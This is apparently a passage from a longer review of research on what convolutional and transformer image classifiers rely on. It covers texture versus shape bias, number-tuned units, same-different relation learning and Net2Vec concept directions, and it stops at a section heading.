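In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose outline and surface belong to different categories. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the original cat photograph. For the altered picture, it gave "Indian elephant" 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

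The full cue-conflict test had 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, including bottles, clocks and trucks. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four of the networks they tested had classified correctly on their own. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

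| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In this experiment, "texture" covered any region with the same statistics throughout, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. Because each bottle has a shape, a network that answered "bottle" might have been responding to a small contour repeated across the picture.

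### Classifying from small patches

An outline is useful only to a network that combines evidence from distant parts of a picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot do this. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with most of the 3×3 kernels replaced by 1×1 kernels, which limits the final receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet scores every patch of that size for each of the 1,000 categories, then averages the scores over the picture. It ignores where the patches are, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a complete bicycle.

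A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of the picture. With patches of this size, the correct category was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet.

Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that contributed most to the network's classifications. The network recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and flamingos by their beaks. Fingers, letters and beaks are local shapes, so BagNets show that small regions are enough to classify most ImageNet images, whether or not those regions contain texture.

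VGG-16, an ordinary network, resembled a BagNet in two tests. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the researchers scrambled the pictures into textures that destroyed the overall shape. The effect of covering several regions more than 30 pixels apart was also roughly the sum of the effects of covering each one alone, so the network was mostly adding up separate pieces of evidence. Distant regions interacted more in deeper networks such as ResNet-152, so a bag of local features describes those networks less accurately.

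### Changing the training pictures

Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether a network would use larger shapes if texture stopped being informative. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives the share of pictures for which the correct label was among the top five guesses, for networks trained and tested on the same collection:

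| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are much less useful in the repainted pictures, but ResNet-50 can make up for most of the loss by using larger regions. Training on these pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% without any change to its architecture.

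Paintings are not essential. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to data augmentation, the random changes that programmers make to training pictures. Standard training cuts out a random piece covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it. A small crop of a beagle may contain nothing but fur, yet its label is still "beagle". The researchers required larger crops and added changes that make surfaces less reliable. Each row below adds to the one above:

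| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Pictures named by shape | Pictures named by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network classified more than three times as many pictures by shape at the end as at the start, so its shape bias did not rise merely because it got worse at recognizing textures. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that the local evidence it stopped using had been useful.

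Other changes affected shape bias less. A self-supervised ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0%, but a supervised one with the same augmentation reached 40.4%. Replacing every convolutional layer with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, left the bias about the same (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for convolution).

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a conflict between two cues measures the wrong thing. A network may follow the texture in a hybrid picture because the texture is more prominent there, and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. They also have three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues carried out the test:

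- The texture cue contains more than texture. It keeps colours and pieces of contour, so a boat painted with "chair" texture has recognisable bits of chair in it.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

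Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give another reason to doubt the human figure. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured how much the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and only 0.29 on textures. People may have answered with the shape partly because they could not identify the texture.

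Kim and colleagues also object to using a ratio to measure shape bias, because a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. When they stored the weights of ResNets with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate but their shape bias rose. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels instead of the 16 categories, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers weren't counted in the ratio.

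### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and weakened one kind of information at a time:

- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid of tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled them.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
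- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from an alphabetical list of category names, with no icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained:

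| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

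The standard ResNet-50 stayed fairly accurate without texture or global shape but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. When they removed two kinds of information at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This ranking depends on the type of image. ResNet-50s trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

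The gap between 80% and 28% is partly because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted only if its probability was above 50%. Counting the network's top guess instead raises the 28% to 36%.

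Using only 16 categories also makes texture look less important, since telling a dog from a truck takes less surface detail than telling one breed of dog from another. Over all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 retained on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories, but the 38% average loss of accuracy without texture suggests that texture matters too.

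### Do shuffled patches create false edges?

Shuffling an image's tiles puts unrelated pixels next to each other, and early kernels respond to the resulting seams as they would to real edges. The seams also cut through local features. A patch 33 pixels wide fits entirely inside a 37-pixel tile at only about 2% of possible positions, so almost every patch of that size in a shuffled image contains a seam. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches should therefore do badly on these images, even though it doesn't use the arrangement of parts. Poor accuracy after shuffling could mean that a network relies on this arrangement, or only that it needs the parts intact.

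The measures that Burgert and colleagues used to check their alterations cannot show whether shuffling adds edges. They report that shuffling preserves 100% of the texture, but they cap the score at 100%, so added edges would not raise it.

A control experiment is more informative. The researchers copied two-pixel strips along the seams of a shuffled picture and laid them over the original, which adds a grid of false edges while leaving every part in place. Accuracy is again a share of the original:

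| Network | Grid | Seam lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 4×4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 8×8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

Burgert and colleagues are right that seams alone do not explain the results. But for the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone reduced accuracy by 40% to 50% as much as the full shuffle did. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so that loss does not measure the effect of false edges alone. Still, ResNet-50's 28% probably exaggerates its dependence on local shape. ConvNeXtV2 gives cleaner evidence, because on the 8×8 grid it lost 9% of its accuracy to the lines and 65% to the shuffle.

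The newer training raised ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. One of its techniques pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, which could have made the network more tolerant of seams. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because lines on the 8×8 grid hurt both versions of ResNet-50 about equally.

A network that does well on shuffled pictures can recognise an object from loose fragments, as people can. The higher score does not show that the network has learned to use global shape, because a shuffled picture has almost none left. Testing whether a network can use the arrangement of parts requires pictures that are impossible to classify without it.

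### Tests of global shape

For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made such pictures with an image generator. Each pair uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Only the arrangement differs between the two pictures. A network scores a point only if it names both correctly from nine categories, so guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

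| Network | Training | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Category labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (vision transformer) | Self-supervised | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Captioned pictures | 77.8% |

The low BagNet score suggests that the places where tiles meet do not reveal the answer. ResNet-50 did better than the BagNet, so it probably uses the arrangement of the tiles to some extent, but it still failed on five pairs out of six. Consistent with this result, two pictures made of the same tiles produced more similar activity in every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, than two pictures of the same animal made of different tiles.

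In the networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, training on stylized pictures or on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on anagram scores. The jump from 22% to 81% in the cue-conflict test may therefore reflect greater use of contours, without much use of how the parts of an object fit together.

The anagrams look like black paintings on a grey background, which puts networks trained mostly on photographs at a disadvantage. SigLIP and DINOv2 used much larger and more varied image collections, so part of their lead may come from exposure to this style in training.

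Kim and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar-looking pictures by choosing categories that are easy to recognise from one cue. Their REFINED-BIAS test has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. Each picture shows only the relevant cue. The score is 1 divided by the correct label's rank among the network's guesses, so a second-place label scores 1/2. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture share of 0.77 in the cue-conflict test.

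This supports the view that the original test exaggerated texture bias. But the result is near one half partly because the researchers chose categories and pictures that made both cues easy to recognise. Their shape pictures also contain both outlines and smaller details, so the test cannot separate global from local shape. The researchers criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture, but both groups find that a standard ResNet-50 relies less on texture than one would infer from the 2018 figures.

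### Why local evidence may be enough

Both the structure of the networks and the task could explain why they depend on local evidence. The structural explanation starts with the effective receptive field, which is narrower than the theoretical one. For a stack of n layers that use k×k kernels with equal weights and move one pixel at a time, Luo and colleagues showed that the bell curve of influence along one axis has a standard deviation of

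σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For twenty layers of 3×3 kernels, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but σ is about 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from a strip 15 pixels wide. The effective field is wider in networks with larger kernels or with layers that shrink the activation map. It is narrower in ResNets, whose skip connections let activity bypass some layers. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide to label street scenes. Before training, its effective field was only about 100 pixels wide, so distant parts of a picture had little influence. Training widened it to about 150 pixels.

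One explanation is that learning how an object's parts are arranged does little to improve performance on the training task. With the usual training objective, the correction to a category's score is proportional to the error in its probability. If a network already gives "beagle" a probability of 98% based on fur and a muzzle, only the remaining 2% drives further learning from that picture. A unit that checked whether the head was in the right place relative to the legs would barely reduce the error. Hermann and colleagues also point to ImageNet's many dog breeds, which have similar outlines, so a network has to tell them apart by their surfaces.

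The same reasoning applies to broad categories. If separate units for fur, feathers and beaks are enough to choose the right label from a thousand, the network gains little from a further unit that responds to every animal.

Changing only the training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20% to 62% in one experiment and to 81% in another, a larger effect than expected if small kernels were the main obstacle. Removing the small kernels also had less effect than the structural explanation predicts. Local attention did not increase the shape bias, and the label-trained ViT-B/16 solved only 23.6% of the anagrams, even though it can relate distant patches within a single layer.

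Networks with small kernels can learn large shapes when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

Structure still seems to matter somewhat. EfficientNet retained only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, despite a modern training recipe. The networks with the highest anagram scores differ from ResNet-50 in both structure and training, so we can't tell from those scores which was responsible. It would be fairer to compare a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same captioned pictures. For now, the task is the better-supported explanation for why standard networks don't go beyond local evidence, though small effective receptive fields probably make it harder for them to do so.

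### What a network uses and what its units encode

These experiments mostly measure a network's final answers, but its hidden layers may contain information that those answers don't reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict pictures from the hidden layers of trained networks. With 16 categories, chance is about 6%. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures. From the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, they identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures. Both networks usually answered with the texture, even though these layers contained considerable information about shape. Some of that information was lost between these layers and the output.

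Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many units encode each kind of information. They repainted photographs with five textures and compared activations across pairs of pictures. Some pairs showed the same photograph in two textures, and others showed two different photographs in the same texture. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to both pictures in a pair of the first type, and a texture unit should do so for the second type. The researchers added up these correlations over a whole layer and converted the totals into numbers of units. For the last stage of each network, which has 2,048 units, they obtained these estimates:

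| Network and training | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches, ImageNet | 284 | 825 | 939 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | 931 |

In the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the share of shape units rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, while the share of texture units fell from 42.2% to 33.8%.

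The absolute numbers should be treated with caution. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, yet their method counts 276 shape units in the smallest BagNet, where no unit has a receptive field more than nine pixels across, so short pieces of contour may be enough to count as shape. The formula also always assigns some units to each group, however weak the correlations are. Comparisons between networks are more reliable, and they suggest that training on stylized pictures shifts a substantial part of the last stage from texture to shape.

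An ablation experiment raises further doubt about sorting units into these groups. Islam and colleagues trained a small network to outline and name the objects in a photograph using only the last stage of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and it reached a mean IoU of 50.9%. Switching off the 300 most shape-specific units reduced this score to 38.0%, and switching off the 300 most texture-specific units reduced it to 37.6%. But switching off 300 units from the "neither" group reduced it almost as much, to 40.0%. Many units probably carry a mixture of shape, texture and other information, so a texture label may describe what a unit responds to most but not everything that later layers can get from it.

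## Experiments on number and on same versus different

Four buttons, four buses and four birds have no texture or outline in common, so the textures and outlines that identify a beagle don't help a network recognise "four". They don't help it recognise "same" or "different" either. Buckner left open whether convolution and pooling could handle number at all. Researchers have tested networks on number and on same versus different using simple drawings, because they can control the size, area and shape of everything in them.

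### Units tuned to a number of dots

A picture with more dots usually has more ink in it, so a unit that measures ink can look like a unit that measures number. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, tried to separate the two. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, then showed it pictures of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots. There were three sets of pictures:

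- In the standard set, all dots had about the same radius, so their total area grew with their number.
- In the second set, the total area and the average distance between dots stayed constant, so more dots meant smaller dots.
- In the third set, the items were circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and for numbers above four they always filled a pentagon of the same circumference.

Each of the three sets had seven pictures for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 pictures. The researchers recorded the last convolutional layer, which has 768 activation maps of 7×7 values. They counted each position in each map as a separate unit, which gave 37,632 units.

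They then applied a two-way analysis of variance, which compares how much a response differs between groups of pictures with how much it varies within each group. A position counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers at the 1% level, did not differ significantly between the three sets, and the effect of number did not depend significantly on the set. Of the 37,632 positions, 3,601 (9.6%) passed.

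Each of these positions responded most to one number of dots, its preferred number, and less the further a picture's number of dots was from it. The preferred number was six or fewer for about 78% of the positions. The tuning curves were wider for larger preferred numbers but had roughly the same width on a logarithmic scale, like those of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to determine, from the responses at these positions alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

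No set of controls can equalise every cue at once. Based on the dimensions Nasr and colleagues give, the total outline length of the dots rises from 44 to about 1,320 pixels in the standard set, and from 123 to about 670 in the second. A position that measured outline length exactly would respond differently to the two sets and fail the test. A position that depended only partly on outline length could pass, because seven pictures per condition are too few to detect a small difference.

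### More pictures and untrained networks

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more pictures. They also applied it to a network with random weights, and to one that they had trained on 9,600 dot pictures to name the number:

| Network | Pictures per number and set | Number-selective positions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 7 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | About 2% |
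| Trained on objects | 80 | 0% |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained on number, familiar dot sizes | 100 | About 60% |
| Trained on number, sizes 50% more varied | 100 | 0% |

Zhang and Wu conclude that the original result came from using too few pictures. But chance alone does not explain it, because only about 1% of positions unresponsive to number should have passed. A larger sample makes effects of both number and appearance easier to detect, and an effect of appearance disqualifies a position. The fall to zero therefore suggests that every position in the object-trained network was somewhat sensitive to appearance, though many may still have varied approximately with number.

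The untrained network is a bigger problem for the idea that these positions represent a learned concept. A team led by Se-Bum Paik at KAIST, a Korean university, also found number tuning in networks with random weights, according to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021). The responses were good enough to compare two numbers even when the total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer. A figure from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) shows one way to make such a network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet, which keeps their values but destroys any pattern that training gave them.

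Paik's team traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose responses simply rise or fall as the number of dots increases. Suppose that one unit rises until there are four dots and then levels off, while another stays level until four and then falls. A later unit adds the two together, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU:

| Dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
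| Falling unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum minus 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The later unit is tuned to four, although neither of its inputs is. With thousands of random combinations, some will have a peak like this by chance. The rising unit might respond only to the amount of edge in the picture.

Nasr and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. Positions whose response rose or fell steadily with number made up only 0.5% of their last layer, and the tuning remained when they switched off all such positions in the network. However, they counted a position as rising or falling only if it had already passed the test for number selectivity. A position that rose with number but also reacted to dot size would have failed that test, so it would have stayed on and could still have contributed to the tuning.

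Later experiments leave the same doubt about what the tuned positions measure. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found positions that respond most to an empty picture and gradually less as dots are added. Removing them specifically impaired the network's judgments of zero, which is evidence that they play a functional role. But a position that responds to the absence of edges would behave the same way. In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded in human, and learned neural networks*, Yu, Su and colleagues found that connecting the dots changed the preferred numbers in VGG-16. The network may treat connected dots as fewer things, but the connections also add contour.

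### Judging number without number-selective positions

A network can also succeed at a number task when almost none of its positions pass the test. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network named the right number for 95.6% of pictures with familiar dot sizes. When the sizes varied 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2%, about ten times the chance rate with 16 possible numbers. Yet with 100 pictures per condition, no position was number-selective for these pictures. The network was still highly accurate for one, two and four dots, and most of its errors were on larger numbers.

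Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), replaced the dots with computer-generated pictures of everyday things such as bottles and doughnuts. They trained one network to name the objects, one to name their number and one to do both. With 16,000 test pictures, 0.39% of positions were number-selective in the first network, 0.05% in the second and 0.19% in the third. Although the network trained only on number had the smallest share, it scored 0.64 on familiar kinds of object, using a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Its scores averaged about 0.54 over two harder sets, one with unfamiliar objects and one in which object size no longer depended on number.

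Brandes and colleagues suggest that the network represents number as a pattern across many units. They cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, in which number was easier to read from an object-trained network after the researchers excluded the number-selective units. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion. When only the units most relevant to behaviour were kept, the number detectors were not critical to how those units represented number.

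It is less clear whether training on objects is enough to produce such a pattern. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that one emerged in AlexNet through training on pictures, without training on number. Brandes and colleagues found little information about number in their object-trained network. They think the task may explain the difference from Chapalain's result, since their network had to distinguish 16 closely spaced numbers, while Chapalain's had to distinguish only six widely spaced ones.

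### An early test with horizontal and vertical shapes

Number is a property of a whole set. Orientation is simpler, but it too applies to shapes of every kind. In an early attempt to teach a convolutional network abstract classes, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (*Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, 2016) trained GoogLeNet from scratch to tell horizontal shapes from vertical ones. After training on 100 filled rectangles of each class, the network classified filled ellipses almost perfectly. With only ten per class, its accuracy was still about 90%.

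Changing how the shapes were drawn hurt performance more than changing the shapes themselves. A network trained on outlines of rectangles did much worse on filled rectangles, and more training pictures did not make its results more consistent. Training on outlines of varied random shapes worked better. The hardest test used random shapes filled with stripes at right angles to the shape's orientation. Some training runs reached perfect accuracy on this test while others did no better than guessing, and nothing during training indicated which would happen.

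### Learning "same" from pairs of shapes

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that, to recognise a relation, a network needs a separate description of each shape and must then base its answer on how the two descriptions compare.

Most experiments use the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems published in 2011. In the first problem, each picture contains two random closed outlines, and the network must determine whether they are identical apart from their position. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine networks with two to six convolutional layers on every problem. The networks did worse on all the same-different problems than on problems about spatial relations, such as whether the largest shape is in the middle. On the hardest problem, in which one shape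 may be a mirror image of the other, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples, while people had learned the rule from about six.

The problems differ in other ways too, so Ricci and colleagues made new pictures for both kinds of question. Each showed small square patterns of black and white pixels. The network had to classify the pictures either by whether two patterns matched or by whether they lay side by side rather than one above the other. It learned the second task quickly in every condition. On the matching task, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance once the picture was wider than 60 pixels. Larger patterns did not cause this problem.

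Ricci and colleagues suspect that the network learned subtraction templates. For example, a kernel with a weight of 1 in one place and −1 ten pixels to the right gives zero if the two pixels match. This works for any pattern, but only for patterns exactly ten pixels apart, so the network needs a separate template for each relative position. Two 4×4 patterns can have about 6,400 relative positions in a picture 60 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. A network with a large stock of templates could classify many pictures correctly without any general way to compare two things.

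The failure on familiar pictures depended on the network. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined the claim using ResNet-50 in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. According to Nautilus, the network's greater depth raised accuracy on the SVRT same-different task above 90%, but the researchers did not test the network on pictures from outside SVRT.

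### Why new kinds of picture are the real test

When one program draws both the training and the test pictures, a network can succeed with a rule that works only for that program's drawings. For example, two random outlines rarely have the same length, so a network could usually judge whether they are the same by comparing lengths. That rule would fail for two arrows that differ only in which way their heads point. Sameness does not depend on the kind of object, so a network that has learned the relation should recognise it in arrows, blots and teapots.

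Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, applied this test to a ResNet-50 that had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it on 28,000 pictures from the first SVRT problem and tested it on nine other kinds. The table gives the AUC for separating "same" pictures from "different" ones, where guessing would give 0.5:

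| Test pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| New outlines of the original kind | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, unclosed outlines | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker lines, shapes paired with scrambled copies | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured lines, filled shapes, joined open squares, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

They then trained networks on all ten kinds of picture, both to judge same versus different and to say whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. On four new kinds, the networks did the position task almost perfectly, so they could evidently process the new shapes. But their same-different AUC was poor on three of the four, including one that differed from a familiar kind only by an added horizontal line.

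Most errors were "different" pairs that the networks scored as "same". In several of the difficult kinds, including the arrows, the two shapes in a "different" pair have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network that compares local features would confuse the two shapes, which fits ResNet-50's low score on the visual anagrams. Comparing local features cannot be the whole explanation, because colouring the lines or filling the shapes also caused failures.

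Puebla and Bowers also fed the two shapes into the networks separately, so that the networks did not have to find them first. This helped with some kinds of picture, but the networks still did not generalise to all of them. The researchers concluded that same-different relations were beyond the convolutional networks of the time.

### Pretraining with captioned pictures

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that the outcome depends heavily on what a network has learned beforehand. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on pairs of squiggles stayed at chance even on new squiggles. One that had already learned from CLIP's captioned pictures did much better. The table gives its accuracy after further training on one kind of object, where guessing would give 50%:

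| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 97.7% | 82.9% | 86.9% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten characters | 82.1% | 97.4% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 56.0% | 78.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| Photographed objects | 50.1% | 59.3% | 93.4% | 97.3% |

A network trained on photographed objects reached 97.3% accuracy on new photographs but performed at chance on squiggles. It had probably learned to compare colours or textures, which squiggles lack. Training on squiggles or characters forced the network to compare shapes, and that ability transferred fairly well. For characters, however, two of the five training runs did substantially worse than the rest.

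After training on squiggles, CLIP's vision transformer reached at least 96.7% accuracy on every other kind of object. In all the pictures used for these tests, two "same" objects match pixel for pixel, so a network could succeed by comparing small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore made 1,024 realistic pictures of pairs of three-dimensional objects on a table, turned to different angles. Without further training, the CLIP transformers typically classified 80% to 90% of them correctly, while the CLIP ResNets did not generalise consistently.

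Both types of network had learned from captioned pictures, so this comparison isolates the effect of architecture better than the anagram test does. The transformer was larger, but among networks trained on ImageNet, a transformer also beat a slightly larger convolutional network on new objects of a familiar kind. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that transformers have an advantage because they can compare distant image patches starting in the first layer.

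*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can learn the same-different relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The earlier failures may therefore be due more to the usual way of training these networks than to a limit on what they can represent.

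### Why photographs would rarely reveal these abilities

Whether single units are tuned, whether a network succeeds at a task and whether it represents a relation are separate questions. The untrained networks had number tuning that they could not have learned. Zhang and Wu's network, which was trained on number, could often name the number without any number-selective positions. ResNet-50 could match familiar outlines but not arrows.

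Discovery methods that rely on natural photographs would seldom detect a single unit's preference for a number, a pattern spread across hundreds of units, or a representation of "same". Suppose that a unit's activation is 2 for four dots, 1 for other numbers of dots and 10 for spotted fabric. Its top photographs would all show spotted fabric, so "spotted" would be a reasonable label, but its preference for four dots would go unnoticed. A pattern spread across hundreds of units would not appear in the label of any one of them. Few photo collections include the matched and mismatched pairs needed to reveal "same".

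## Searching many units for a named higher-level concept

To find patterns spread over many units, some methods start with a named concept, such as "dog" or "animal", and look for the combination of units in a layer that best detects it.

### Learning a weight for every unit

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* for combining units because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so some concepts must share units. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden lists 1,197 concepts. The argument assumes that the network needs most of those concepts, which is doubtful if it only has to choose among 1,000 object names.

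For each concept, Net2Vec learns a weight for every unit in a layer. At each position in a picture, it computes

M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ] )

where Aₖ is the value of unit k's activation map at that position and Tₖ is the unit's 0.5% threshold from Network Dissection. The square bracket equals 1 if the unit is above its threshold and 0 if it is not. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the position counts as "dog" if that number is above 0.5, which means that the sum is above zero.

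Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1.2 for a muzzle unit, 0.8 for a fur unit and −1.5 for a carpet unit. A furry muzzle scores 2.0 and counts as a dog. A shaggy carpet that activates the fur and carpet units scores −0.7 and does not, although the fur unit alone would have marked both as dogs.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of pictures and tested them on another, so a combination could do worse than a single unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts at marking a concept's pixels, and for 88.1% at telling whether a picture contained the concept. Most failures involved concepts with few training pictures or very small objects. Although random directions matched concepts less well than single units in the rotation experiment, Net2Vec shows that a direction fitted to a concept usually matches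 it better than any single unit.

Performance at telling whether a picture contained a concept stopped improving at about 50 units for most types of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Some units were also used for several concepts, such as unit 66, which responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The weights for "dog" were similar to those for "cat" (0.81, where 1 means identical proportions) and "horse" (0.73). This might reflect a broader category, but furry four-legged animals also look alike.

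### Testing with concept activation vectors

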